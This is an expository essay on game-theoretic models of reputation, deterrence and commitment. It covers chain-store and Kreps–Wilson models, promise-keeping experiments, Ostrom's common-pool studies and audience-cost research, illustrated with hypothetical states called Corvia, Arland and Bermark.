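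Bermark's parliament might vote never to give up its claim to the province on the same day Arland's signs a treaty to defend it. Both governments would then want a way out, but each would want the other to back down. Schelling thought that fear of such a collision could discourage people from making commitments. Mutual pledges like the flexible commanders' are less likely to collide, because each allows for the other, but the two sides must first agree on terms, and each will want to set them.

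## Models of reputation when many possible challengers are watching

When a government answers a claim, other possible claimants are usually watching. Suppose that a country called Corvia has twenty regions, and that one of them, which Corvia conquered decades ago, demands self-rule. Corvia's ministers may privately think the demand is just and still refuse it, because the other nineteen regions have grievances about taxes, language or oil. The ministers may fear that later claimants will quote whatever principle they gave for conceding. They may also fear that later claimants will ignore the principle and conclude that this government gives in to demands. Game theorists have mostly studied the second fear, of looking weak, usually in models with shops instead of regions. The political scientist Barbara Walter has looked for its effects in data on separatist movements.

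### The chain-store paradox

*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) introduced the standard model, in which a chain store faces one possible competitor after another. In Corvia's version, the regions decide in turn whether to demand self-rule, and each sees what happened to those before it. A region gains 0.5 if the government concedes, loses 0.5 if the government resists, and gets 0 if it makes no demand. The government gets 2 from a region that makes no demand, 0 if it concedes and −1 if it resists. Resisting the first demand leaves the government 1 worse off than conceding, but it seems clearly worthwhile as a way to discourage the other nineteen regions.

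Resisting early demands to deter later ones fails if everyone knows the payoffs. When the twentieth and last region makes its demand, there is no one left to deter, so the government concedes. The nineteenth region knows that the twentieth will make a demand whatever happens. Resisting the nineteenth therefore can't deter anyone, and the government concedes there too. The same reasoning applies back to the first region, so all twenty make demands and the government grants every one.

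Selten called this a "disturbing disagreement" between game theory and plausible behaviour, and thought that explaining it might require a theory of limited rationality. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9*, brings out how odd the result is. If the first 100 of 1,000 challengers have all met resistance, the theory still tells the next one to expect none, although that prediction has just failed 100 times in a row. (Dustin Tingley and Walter have had volunteers play a similar game in a laboratory.)

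### How a small doubt restores deterrence

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, removed the paradox by making the challengers slightly unsure about the defender. Suppose each region thinks there is a 5 percent chance that Corvia's government is a *hard-liner*, which would rather resist than concede even if nobody were watching, and a 95 percent chance that it is an ordinary government with the payoffs above.

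Only a hard-liner would resist the last region, so that region stays quiet if it thinks the chance of a hard-liner is above 50 percent. For the region before it, the threshold is 25 percent. Suppose that region's belief is exactly 25 percent and an ordinary government would resist a third of the time. The region then faces resistance with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × ⅓ = 0.5, which makes a demand worth nothing on average. If the government does resist, the last region's belief in a hard-liner rises from 25 to 50 percent, where it is indifferent between making a demand and staying quiet. An ordinary government therefore has something to gain from resisting. The threshold halves again with each additional region still to come, so a region stays quiet if its belief exceeds 0.5ⁿ, where n is the number of regions left, including itself.

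| Regions left, including this one | Stays quiet if its belief in a hard-liner exceeds | At a belief of 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0001% | stays quiet |
| 5 | 3.125% | stays quiet |
| 4 | 6.25% | makes a demand |
| 3 | 12.5% | makes a demand |
| 2 | 25% | makes a demand |
| 1 | 50% | makes a demand |

The first sixteen regions therefore stay quiet. Each of the first fifteen would certainly meet resistance if it made a demand, because even an ordinary government would resist to keep the rest quiet. The sixteenth would meet resistance with probability 0.8. The seventeenth makes its demand because the probability of resistance is only 0.4. If the government resists, the regions raise their estimate of the chance that it is a hard-liner to 12.5 percent, and the eighteenth region is undecided.

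An ordinary government can expect a total of 32 from this, compared with 0 when everyone knew its payoffs, and it never has to resist any of the first sixteen regions. Even if the regions saw only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the government was a hard-liner, the first eleven would stay quiet. With the same doubt and a thousand regions instead of twenty, all but the last nine would stay quiet.

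Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result by giving challengers a different doubt about the defender. In their model, the defender would always rather concede to a single challenge considered alone, but challengers suspect that it may follow a simple rule, such as always fighting. They trace the paradox to the assumption that the payoffs are *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Even if all twenty regions knew that Corvia's ministers would rather concede, deterrence could survive as long as each region was unsure whether the others knew.

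Actual cases are harder to interpret. Milgrom and Roberts mention British and American government studies from the early twentieth century, which found that shipping lines used "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers. They admit that it is hard to tell whether the lines were also trying to deter other potential entrants.

These payoffs are the same whether or not a region's claim is just. The conquered region stays quiet for the same reason as a region that only wants lower taxes, so a region's silence does not show that its people are content. The ministers also don't have to refuse a just claim in public until near the end, which may make the policy more comfortable for them than it should be.

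### Challengers with reputations of their own

A reputation for toughness can't deter challengers who would make their demand even if they were certain to meet resistance, perhaps because they value the protest itself. In a second model, Kreps and Wilson suppose that one region can renew its demand repeatedly and that the government suspects it of being this kind of challenger. Both sides then have a reputation to protect. Even if both are ordinary, they may keep fighting at a loss, each hoping the other will give in first.

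After allowing for what each side has at stake, the side that can more plausibly claim to be stubborn has the advantage. Suppose the region still thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the government is a hard-liner. In a continuous-time version of the model with the payoffs used here, the outcome depends on whether the government puts the chance that the region is a die-hard above or below the square root of 0.05, or about 22 percent. Below that threshold, an ordinary region may back down at once, while above it an ordinary government may concede at once. A government that refuses a just claim in order to look tough may therefore teach the claimant to do the same.

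Another criticism is that the prediction depends on what the 5 percent doubt is about. If regions suspected instead that the government might be one that always concedes, Selten's result would still hold. Kreps and Wilson suspected that the right choice of small doubt could produce almost any prediction, and wrote that game theory does not help in choosing it.

### What a patient player can secure

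Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, partly answered this criticism. They considered a long-lived player who meets an endless series of opponents, each of whom plays once. They assumed that one of the player's possible types always takes the action the player would most like to commit to. However small that type's probability, and whatever other types are possible, a patient enough player can secure nearly what it would get if it could commit.

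Resistance can surprise an audience only a limited number of times. Suppose the audience gives Corvia a 1 percent chance of being a hard-liner, and regions make demands only when they think resistance is less than 50 percent likely. When Corvia resists, Bayes' rule divides the audience's belief that it is a hard-liner by the probability the audience had given to resistance. That probability was below a half, so the belief at least doubles. Starting from 1 percent, it can double six times, to 64 percent, but a seventh doubling would take it past 100. So Corvia can resist at most six times while the audience still expects a concession. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, proves that the general limit is the logarithm of the prior (here 1 percent) divided by the logarithm of the threshold (here 50 percent), which gives 6.6 and so allows at most six acts of resistance.

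The audience only has to expect Corvia to resist the next time. It may expect this even if it thinks Corvia is an ordinary government protecting its reputation rather than a hard-liner.

The value of the guarantee depends on how patient Corvia is. If Corvia values each round at 99 percent of the one before, six rounds of resistance followed by permanent quiet are worth an average of about 1.82 per round, close to the 2 it would get by binding itself. At 90 percent, the average is about 0.59. A government that expects to lose the next election may not find six rounds of resistance worthwhile.

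### A reputation for restraint

The same theorem covers restraint. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) uses the example of a firm that wants customers to trust it but is tempted to do careless work once they do. Arland is in a similar position if a different neighbour decides each year whether to reduce its border defences. With the paper's payoffs, Arland gets 2 from restraint towards a neighbour that trusts it and 3 from exploiting one. Against a neighbour that stays on guard, it gets 0 from restraint and 1 from aggression. A neighbour trusts Arland if it thinks restraint is more than 50 percent likely.

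If Arland and a neighbour met only once, Arland would be aggressive, the neighbour would stay on guard, and Arland would get 1. But suppose the neighbours think there is a 1 percent chance that Arland always shows restraint. If Arland shows restraint every year, at most six neighbours can stay on guard. After that, Arland gets 2 a year.

At best, a reputation can replace a commitment device, so a reputation for never fighting back would tempt a greedy Bermark just as a binding pledge would. Against Bermark, Arland would most like to commit to showing restraint towards neighbours that hold back and resisting those that don't. But neighbours who have only seen Arland at peace cannot tell this policy from one of never fighting back.

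It also matters that each neighbour plays only once. Suppose instead that Arland faces Bermark every year, and Bermark thinks about the future too. Bermark might then suspect that Arland will hold back only until Bermark disarms. Wolitzky points out that past restraint cannot disprove this suspicion, because Bermark has not yet disarmed. Bermark would have to disarm to test it, which it is afraid to do. Random errors can help, because they occasionally show each side how the other responds to events that would not otherwise have happened.

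### Conduct that others see badly

A reputation forms more slowly when reports are unreliable. Suppose an uncommitted Arland would show restraint half the time. If observers saw its conduct accurately, seven restrained acts in a row would raise their belief that it is committed from 1 percent to above 50 percent. If one report in five were wrong, a report of restraint would be weaker evidence, and false reports of aggression would undo some of the progress. A committed Arland would then need about 24 acts on average to reach the same level of belief.

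Fudenberg and Levine later extended their guarantee to conduct that others observe with errors. But the guarantee covers the player's average payoff from the beginning, and doesn't imply that a reputation lasts. Martin Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved in 2004 that, under fairly general conditions, a reputation built on imperfect reports eventually disappears. Once neighbours are confident in Arland, they will attribute a single report of aggression to error, so Arland can lapse occasionally without losing their trust. As it keeps lapsing, its neighbours eventually learn from the reports that it isn't committed to restraint.

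Reputations can last longer if observers keep having a reason to learn, which they may have because they think a new government could have replaced the old one or because they remember only recent years. But in one model with short memories that Wolitzky describes, a player with a clean recent record always exploits the trust it has earned, and then starts building its record again.

The guarantee can fail if the relationship may end before a player establishes a reputation. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) shows this for games in which the players' own actions can end the relationship. Levine (2021) describes a trap in which a player with a bad reputation behaves dishonestly because nobody would trust it anyway, and so keeps the bad reputation. A very patient player escapes the trap, but the trap is the only equilibrium for a range of moderate patience.

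### When wanting to look good does harm

Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, constructed an example in which a well-meaning car mechanic loses everything because he cares about his reputation. Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic has the same payoffs as the motorist, say a gain of 1 from the right repair and a loss of 2 from the wrong one. A bad mechanic always replaces the engine. Later motorists see which repairs the mechanic has done, but not whether the cars needed them.

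Suppose motorists start with a 1 percent suspicion that the mechanic is bad. A good mechanic replaces an engine half the time and a bad one always does, so each new engine doubles the odds that he is bad. After eight in a row, motorists would be too suspicious to hire him. A single tune-up would prove that he is good. So after seven engines in a row, a good mechanic who cares about future business will do a tune-up even if the eighth car needs an engine.

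The eighth motorist can work this out and stays away, because a mechanic who gives every car a tune-up is wrong half the time, which leaves the motorist 0.5 worse off on average. A seventh engine replacement would therefore end the mechanic's business, so he would already be tempted to do a false tune-up after six. The same reasoning runs back to the first motorist, much as in the chain-store game, and nobody ever hires the mechanic, even though he is 99 percent likely to be good.

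This version assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good, and that the mechanic values the next round at more than three quarters of the present one. Without the assumption about hiring, he sometimes gets work, but his average payoff still falls towards zero as he becomes more patient, whereas patience helped Corvia's government and Arland.

Corvia also benefits when the regions stay quiet, whereas the mechanic loses his chance to prove himself when motorists stay away. In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) identify two main conditions for reputation to be harmful. The other party must be free not to take part, and any conduct good enough to attract it must sometimes look like that of a bad type.

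Both conditions could hold for a sincere rescuer. Suppose threatened peoples can ask Arland for help, and some crises need mediators while others need troops. A would-be conqueror in Arland's place would send troops every time. Outsiders see the troops but can't tell whether they were necessary. After several armed rescues, a sincere Arland may send mediators to a massacre that only troops could stop, because sending troops again would make it look like a conqueror. Threatened peoples who expect this would stop asking for help.

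A later inquiry may not remedy the harm. Ely and colleagues show that it persists even if later motorists learn how the repairs turned out, unless that information is perfectly accurate. The harm can also disappear if the mechanic is sufficiently more likely to be always honest than to be bad. Ely and Välimäki found that the losses can be avoided when all the parties have long-run aims. A permanent ally might accept one doubtful intervention in order to learn about Arland, while a people that expects to need rescuing only once has no reason to take that risk for others.

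Reputation can also distort what people say. Wolitzky's *Lecture 10* (2024) describes Stephen Morris's model "Political Correctness", in which an honest adviser worries about seeming biased. If honest and biased advisers both care much more about a later, more important decision, neither gives useful advice on the first. A government might similarly stop citing a true principle once opportunists have made it suspect. Arland would then avoid helping Bermark's foreign minister, but it would also stop explaining its own real rescues.

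### Principles as places to stop

Corvia's ministers might be able to grant the conquered region's claim without seeming ready to grant every other one. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling argued that anyone who makes a concession needs an obvious place to stop. A negotiator who has demanded 60 percent can retreat to 50 and hold there, but if he retreats to 49, his opponent will expect him to keep sliding. Retreating troops may make a stand at a river because both armies expect them to. A principle can mark such a place by separating the claims a government will grant from those it will not.

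Suppose, in the Kreps and Wilson model, that Corvia announces it will grant self-rule only to regions it conquered after 1950, and that five of the twenty qualify. A principled government, which takes the place of the hard-liner in the model, grants those five claims and would rather resist any other. An ordinary government grants the five claims too, so the regions learn nothing from the concessions and still see a 5 percent chance that the government is principled. Of the remaining fifteen regions, the first eleven stay quiet and only the last four have reason to make demands, as before. Corvia makes five concessions because of the principle, but the ministers may not regard them as losses if they think the claims are just.

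If the regions had thought that a tough government would never concede anything, the first concession would have proved that Corvia's government was ordinary, and the other nineteen regions would all have made demands. The same concession can therefore be harmless or ruinous, depending on what the regions believe a tough government would concede. A principle that Corvia announced years earlier is more likely to shape that belief than one its ministers think of on the day they concede.

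The principle stops working if later claimants can make themselves qualify under it. No region can change the date on which Corvia conquered it, although it may dispute the records. But if Corvia promises self-rule to any "oppressed" region, all twenty can say that they are oppressed. If the condition is that the state has killed civilians, a region can provoke the killing, which would be a case of manufactured conditions. A concession raises a region's payoff by 0.5, so a region will try to meet any condition that lowers its payoff by less than that. If organising and winning a referendum lowers it by 0.1, every region will hold one. Ideally the condition would be easy to meet for regions with the grievance Corvia has in mind and hard for the rest, as in Spence's model of education. A large majority in a secret ballot might come close to this if the grievance is that people do not want to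 be ruled from the capital.

A cutoff date is easier to defend against false claimants than against honest ones. A region that Corvia conquered in 1949 has the same complaint as one it conquered in 1951. If the ministers make an exception for it, the regions conquered in 1948 and 1947 will expect one too. If they refuse, they must explain why conquest was wrong only after 1950. They could say that the line had to go somewhere, but they would then be admitting that the moral reason they gave for the first concession also supports claims they intend to resist.

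## Experiments on restraint, promises and public commitments

The chain-store model implies that Corvia's ministers should resist the first region more firmly when many regions are watching than when few are. Experimenters can test this kind of claim by paying people to play the game and changing the number of challengers. They have tested restraint, promises and shared agreements in much the same way, and have used surveys to study whether voters punish leaders who go back on a public threat.

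### Toughness in front of four or eight challengers

For *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter (2011) recruited players through a laboratory at Princeton University. One player, the defender, faced either four or eight challengers in turn. The defender got 300 points each time a challenger stayed out. If the challenger entered, an ordinary defender got 160 points for giving way and 70 for fighting. One defender in three was a committed type who always did better by fighting. Challengers knew these odds and could see how the defender had treated earlier challengers.

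With eight challengers, the model predicts that ordinary defenders would always fight any of the first three who entered, so those three will stay out. With four challengers, it predicts that ordinary defenders will give way more often at the start and that about 36 percent of challengers will enter in each round until the defender gives way.

The players did not behave as the model predicts. More than 80 percent of the first challengers entered in the four-challenger game, and the rate was about as high with eight. Most ordinary defenders gave way to the first challenger in both games. Ordinary defenders who faced eight challengers fought the first one 24 percentage points less often than those who faced four, although the model predicts they would fight it more often.

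The payoffs may partly explain why the number of challengers mattered so little. An ordinary defender lost 90 points by fighting and gained an extra 140 for each later challenger it kept out. Deterring one was enough to make up for that loss, whether three more challengers were coming or seven. Whether there were any later challengers did matter, since ordinary defenders chose to fight only 8 percent of the time in a follow-up without them.

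A record of fighting also deterred challengers, who were significantly more likely to enter if they had seen the defender give way. Defenders played the whole sequence four times and fought early challengers more often as they gained experience. Even with experience, ordinary defenders facing eight challengers gave way to the first about half the time. Several explained afterwards that they had given way because it earned them 160 points, more than the 70 for fighting.

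Other defenders kept fighting until the second-to-last challenger, long after fighting had stopped being worthwhile under the model. Many individuals either nearly always gave way or nearly always fought. This may explain some of the late fighting, because the only defenders who had never given way by then were those who tended to fight.

Corvia's ministers could therefore expect some regions to test them early, even where the model predicts that all of them will stay quiet. Some challengers may also have entered out of resentment. A challenger who stayed out got 95 points while the defender got 300, and some complained that the game favoured defenders. A region that feels cheated by the capital might make a demand for a similar reason.

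### Partners who never retaliate

A player can also become known for never fighting back. Shure, Meeker and Hansford (1965), in *The effectiveness of pacifist strategies in bargaining games*, paired each subject with a simulated pacifist partner. The two had to share a communication channel, and a subject could earn more by monopolising it. Either could force the other off with electric shocks, but the pacifist refused to use them, and most subjects kept exploiting him.

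Other early experiments with two players gave similar results. *Suckers or Saviors?* (Weber and Murnighan, 2008) reviews several of them. In one from 1965, players at first cooperated with a partner who always cooperated (the "Gandhi strategy"), but those who realised that nothing would provoke the partner tended to stop cooperating altogether. In another, from 1967, turning the other cheek eventually led to less cooperation than cooperating only when the partner did. One would expect roughly these results if many of the players resembled the greedy adversary, who attacks whenever it expects no resistance.

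Weber and Murnighan studied groups of four. In most of their studies, each player received 60 units per round and could keep or contribute them. A contribution gave every member 40 units, including the contributor, so players always lost 20 units on their own contribution. Each player got 160 units if all four contributed and 60 if nobody did.

They were mainly interested in people who contributed in every round whatever the others did. They first looked for them in data from two older experiments. In one, with 80 participants, they examined 35 groups that had played together for six rounds, nine of which included at least one steady contributor. The other members of those nine groups contributed an average of 1.96 times in the last four rounds, compared with 1.34 times for members of the remaining groups. But this does not show that the steady contributors caused the difference, because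 it is easier to keep contributing when others do.

To test causation, the researchers planted an assistant who contributed in all 20 rounds. In the first of these experiments, with 48 students, the assistant's partners contributed an average of 9.5 times in the last 16 rounds, compared with 6.95 times for students in groups without an assistant. The difference was larger near the end, when partners contributed 65 percent of the time and students in the other groups 36 percent. In a second experiment, partners contributed about 11 times in the last 16 rounds, compared with only 4 in the comparison groups.

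These comparisons probably exaggerate the effect. In both experiments, Weber and Murnighan excluded from the comparison any group in which a student who wasn't planted had contributed steadily. They excluded one group from the first experiment and five of the nine from the second, and these were mostly groups that had cooperated well. With those groups included, the comparison averages rise to roughly 8.3 and 9, and the planted contributor seems to have added only one or two contributions per partner over 16 rounds. That is still a benefit, and quite different from the exploitation that Shure and colleagues reported.

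The number of players may partly explain the difference, because in a larger group a smaller change in each partner's behaviour can cover the cost of setting an example. Suppose a player who would otherwise contribute in half of 16 rounds contributes in all of them. The eight extra contributions cost her 160 units, and she gains 40 from each additional contribution by another member, so she breaks even if her partners make four more contributions in total. With three partners, that is an average of 1.33 each, while a single partner would have to make all four.

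The other people present may also have mattered. Subjects in the pacifist experiment believed they belonged to a team, and their supposed teammates urged them to dominate the channel. In the groups of four, an observer could see one person contributing all the time and others sometimes joining in, which Weber and Murnighan think made cooperation seem normal. In their second experiment with a planted contributor, people in groups with a steady contributor did report stronger cooperative norms, though they answered after playing and may have been describing their own behaviour. The contributor's status affected how much credit they got. When the assistant posed as a doctoral student, 54 percent of the partners ranked the assistant as the most influential member of the group, or tied for it, but every partner ranked the assistant as the least influential when the assistant posed as a part-time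 secretary.

The gains from exploitation differed too. Someone who refused to contribute gained 20 units, whereas someone who monopolised the channel could take most of the winnings. Weber and Murnighan's other older data set, with 108 economics students, suggests that the size of the gain matters. In some groups, students gained 25 percent of every token they kept instead of contributing, and in others they gained 70 percent. The others contributed more in groups with a steady contributor, but only where the gain was 25 percent.

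*Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* reports a more direct test in which people played eight versions of a prisoner's dilemma online, with one player moving first. The second player was more likely to return cooperation when defecting would gain him less and when it would hurt the first player more. Few second players returned cooperation in all eight games. Whether a person behaves like a fearful or a greedy adversary may therefore depend on how much he would gain by defecting, as well as on his character.

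If Arland renounces force against Bermark, its position is much closer to the pacifist's, because it has one opponent, who might gain a whole province. A government that gives up preventive war in the hope that nine others will follow is more like a member of one of Weber and Murnighan's groups, and its steady restraint might encourage some of the nine. But it should not expect to do better than they do. A steady contributor could earn more than people in other groups, but never more than the members of her own group who contributed less.

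### Why people keep promises

In the simplest model of cheap talk, an unenforceable promise has no effect if the speaker wants to be believed whether or not he plans to keep it. Charness and Dufwenberg tested this prediction at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in *Promises and Partnership* (2006). Player A could walk away, leaving both players with $5, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, which meant A had a five-in-six chance of receiving $12 and otherwise received nothing. An A who received nothing therefore could not be sure that B had kept the $14.

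Without messages, 20 of 45 Bs (44 percent) chose to roll. When B could first send A a handwritten note, 28 of 42 (67 percent) did. When Charness and Dufwenberg raised the payoff for walking away to $7, notes from B produced a similar increase, from 25 to 49 percent. Notes from A to B had no such effect, so A seems to have gained less from asking for good treatment than from receiving a promise of it.

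In the two versions where B could write, 79 percent of those who promised to roll did so, compared with 33 percent of those who did not promise. Part of this gap must come from who chose to promise, since someone who already meant to roll had little reason not to say so. But a promise was still useful information for A, whose expected payoff from trusting B was $10 times the chance that B would roll. At the rates without notes, this was $4.44 when walking away paid $5, and $2.50 when it paid $7. After a promise, it was $7.50 and $8.33, more than walking away paid in either version.

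Charness and Dufwenberg explain these results by *guilt aversion*, meaning that people dislike letting others down. In their model, B's guilt from not rolling is 10 × γ × τ, where γ measures how sensitive B is to guilt and τ is B's estimate of how likely A thinks he is to roll. He rolls if 14 − 10γτ is less than 10, so γτ must exceed 0.4. A promise raises A's expectations, and B knows this, so he would feel guiltier about cheating. As the model predicts, B players who rolled thought that A players expected more of them. In the $5 version with notes, they guessed on average that A players put the chance of rolling at 73 percent, while B players who did not roll guessed 45 percent.

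This could also happen if people who plan to behave well assume that others expect it of them, or if people dislike breaking their word, whatever anyone expects. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated these explanations in an experiment with 192 students in Jena, Germany. Pairs of students chatted before learning which of them would decide how to divide the money, and most promised to be generous. Vanberg then gave half of the deciders a new partner, whose earlier chat they could read. The deciders knew about the switch, but their partners did not. Partners who had received a promise therefore had much the same expectations whether or not they still faced the person who had made it.

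| Deciders who had made a promise | Chose to roll | Average belief about what the partner expected (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Still with the person they had promised | 73% | 0.80 |
| With a new partner who had received someone else's promise | 54% | 0.76 |
| With a new partner who had received no promise | 52% | 0.62 |

In Vanberg's experiment, deciders kept their own promises more often than they honoured other people's, even though they thought their partners' expectations were nearly the same in both cases. Someone else's promise raised what deciders thought the partner expected by 0.14 but hardly changed what they did. Vanberg concludes that people want to keep their own word. The result does not entirely rule out guilt about expectations, because people might care only about expectations they raised themselves.

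Governments rely on each other's promises long after the ministers who made them have left office. If new ministers treat their predecessors' promises as Vanberg's deciders treated promises made by strangers, they may feel little obligation even when they know a neighbour is counting on them. This is only an analogy, since the students in Jena did not inherit an office or a treaty along with someone else's promise. But it suggests that a pledge may be more likely to be kept if each new government renews it in its own name.

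How people make a promise may also matter. In *Broken Promises* (2008), Charness and Dufwenberg let players send either a ready-made promise or nothing, and people behaved much as they had when no messages were possible. If the same is true of governments, signing a standard declaration may do less than having a leader explain to a particular neighbour what the government will do.

The original finding has also held up in other experiments. In his baseline test, Vanberg found that communication raised the share of people who rolled from 51 to 74 percent. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a double-blind version of the original experiment, designed to remove any wish to impress an outside observer. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original. So at least some people kept their word when nobody could give them credit for it, behavior that the simplest models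 of opportunists leave out.

### Agreements with and without penalties

Thomas Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested agreements and penalties separately and together. In groups of eight, each person received tokens every round and could invest them at a fixed return or in a shared resource. The shared resource paid well when the group invested little in it, but less and less as the group invested more. Each person was tempted to invest more in it than was good for the group, as fishermen can ruin a fishery by each taking a little more.

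In some groups, players could discuss a common plan either once or before every round, though nobody had to follow it. In others, they could pay a fee to fine another player a larger amount. The table shows each group's earnings from the shared resource as a percentage of the most it could have earned.

| Version | Before fines and fees | After fines and fees |
|---|---|---|
| No talk and no penalties | 21% | 21% |
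| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated discussion | 73% | 73% |
| Penalties without talk | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, in which the group chose to have penalties | 93% | 90% |

Talking among players helped a great deal, even without penalties. Penalties on their own made people invest somewhat more carefully, but the fines and fees cost more than the group gained. Some players who had been fined took revenge on others without knowing who had fined them. This was wasteful partly because, under Myerson's rule about threats, a fine deters overuse only to the extent that overusers are more likely to pay it than other players. After a discussion, players knew what counted as overuse, so they had less need for fines and could target overusers more accurately.

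The 90 percent figure comes from groups that chose to have penalties, and such groups may have been more cooperative from the start. Groups that had the same choice and rejected penalties earned about 56 percent. When the experimenters imposed penalties after one discussion instead of leaving the choice to the group, earnings after costs were about 67 percent, which is better than one discussion alone but slightly worse than repeated discussion.

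Ostrom again stressed in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, that letting people talk reduces overharvesting and raises joint earnings. She and other colleagues later tried a more lifelike game, which Reason magazine describes. Five players moved figures around a computer screen to harvest tokens. The game started with 210 tokens, which multiplied if left alone long enough, so a patient group could harvest up to 665 in a four-minute session. Penalties again failed to raise the harvest unless the players could also talk.

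These findings give some support to shared pledges, such as one that ten governments might make about preventive war. The governments could meet regularly, agree on what each will not do, and reserve penalties for clear breaches. But everyone in these groups benefited from the shared resource and took part in the discussion. Bermark may gain more from Corvia's province than from any agreement, and a government that refuses to join the talks may never feel bound by what the others agree.

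### When leaders threaten in public

In a second laboratory experiment, Tingley and Walter let defenders send challengers threats that cost nothing to make. The threats kept out some early challengers, and defenders who had made them were more willing to fight. Political scientists who study governments, though, have paid more attention to threats that become harder to back down from once the public has heard them.

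The American political scientist James Fearon set out the best-known theory in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). In his model, the leaders of two states can attack, back down or let a crisis continue. The longer the crisis continues in public, the higher each leader's audience cost, which is the harm the leader would suffer at home for backing down. Eventually both costs may be so high that neither leader will retreat. A leader whose audience cost rises quickly can show resolve with less escalation, and Fearon suggested that this gives democracies an advantage.

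In the simple game of invasion, Arland gets 1 from accepting Bermark's invasion of Corvia and 0 from resisting it. If its prime minister publicly promises to resist and would lose 2 at home by breaking the promise, accepting is worth −1. That is worse than resisting, so the threat is credible. A prime minister who planned to give way would lose 2 if Bermark invaded anyway, which is a reason not to make the threat.

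These costs are hard to measure in real crises. If the theory is right, leaders whose public would punish them severely for backing down will usually avoid empty threats, so historians will seldom see the punishment. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), the political scientist Michael Tomz therefore used a survey experiment, in which more than a thousand American adults read about a country that sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one version, the US president said that the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to use force against the invader but then did nothing. The invader succeeded in both versions.

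Of those who read that the president had stayed out, 33 percent disapproved of how he had handled the situation, compared with 49 percent of those who read about the empty threat. Since Tomz assigned the versions at random and the United States ended up doing nothing in both, the threat must have caused the 16-point difference. In further versions, disapproval rose more when the president had gone beyond words before backing down.

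Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger argued in *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016) that Tomz's comparison between staying out and backing down after a threat combines two reactions. Some people dislike a president who breaks his word, while others dislike that he threatened war at all. They added a version in which the president made the threat and carried it out. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 percent approve of staying out, 50 percent approve of threatening and then fighting, and 40 percent approve of threatening and then backing down. Tomz's comparison would give a penalty of 20 points. Kertzer and Brutger's method would attribute 10 of those points to the threat and 10 to the inconsistency.

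Their results suggest that the earlier experiments exaggerated how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance between the two reactions depends on whom a leader is trying to please. Only the penalty for inconsistency ties the leader's hands. If Arland's prime minister has already lost support by threatening war, she does not get it back by fighting. In the example, she would lose 2 in total for an empty threat, but if 1.5 of that was for making the threat, backing down would cost only a further 0.5. Accepting the invasion would again be better than resisting it. The early loss could still show Bermark that she took the matter seriously, since someone who cared less might not have risked it. (The method has a weakness, which is that the added version includes a war as well as a threat. Some of the lost approval may be for the fighting.)

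Leaders can also explain a retreat. In a 2012 survey experiment, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that Americans punished a president less for backing down if he said that new information had changed his mind. Arland's prime minister might say that new reports from the province show the Corvian police were worse than anyone knew, so Bermark's invasion falls under Arland's own declaration after all. An opponent who borrows a principle may therefore make it politically easier for the leader who stated it to abandon a threat.

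### Whether leaders use audience costs

Historians and some political scientists object that real leaders seldom commit themselves in this way. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), argue that leaders usually prefer vague threats to keep their options open. They also think that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier statement. If voters believe that national honour requires a response, they may punish inaction even when the leader has threatened nothing. An opposing dictator may not understand or believe that democratic voters would punish a retreat.

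For *Audience Costs* (2012), the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen crises between great powers. He looked for cases in which a democratic government's public commitment convinced its opponent that the government could not back down, and found little evidence that this decided any of the crises. Governments judged each other's intentions mainly by other things, such as the balance of power and the interests at stake.

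A supporter of Fearon's theory could answer that leaders avoid clear threats because backing down would hurt them politically. That would explain why empty threats are rare, and it fits the surveys. But it is a poor defence of the idea that leaders deliberately use audience costs to convince opponents, because a leader who stays vague to avoid those costs has not committed herself to act. Tomz's respondents read about a president who had made a clear threat, so their answers cannot show how often a real president would make one. Arland should therefore not assume that announcing a principle, even with great ceremony, will persuade Bermark that Arland must act on it.

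### Small stakes and hypothetical questions

The sums in the laboratory experiments were small. A person who broke a promise in Santa Barbara gained $4, and Tingley and Walter's players earned between $18 and $30 for nearly an hour. If most people will give up $4 to keep their word, that is little evidence of what a government would do if it could gain a province by breaking its own. The online prisoner's dilemmas suggest that cooperation becomes less common as the temptation grows, but they tested only payoffs that an experimenter could afford. A government can also lose far more than a player could. A contributor whose partners all kept their money lost 20 units and could try again in the next round, while a country that holds back when it is invaded may not get another chance.

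The subjects also decided for themselves, whereas ministers decide for millions of people, after consulting generals and lawyers. Ministers may feel they have no right to sacrifice their country's interests to their own conscience. But they usually have more time to think than a student does, and advisers who can point out that a tempting gain, like the 160 points in the experiment, will lead to a larger loss later. Tingley and Walter warn that reputation building among undergraduates does not show that state leaders will behave the same way.

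The surveys have the opposite problem, because their stakes were enormous but hypothetical. Respondents learned within about a minute that the president had made a threat and failed to carry it out, and no opposition politician or government spokesman told them how to interpret this. In a real crisis, many voters would miss the original statement, and others would hear from their own party that the president had kept his word. Disapproval in a survey also doesn't show that a president would lose an election, which may be years away and decided by other issues, such as food prices.

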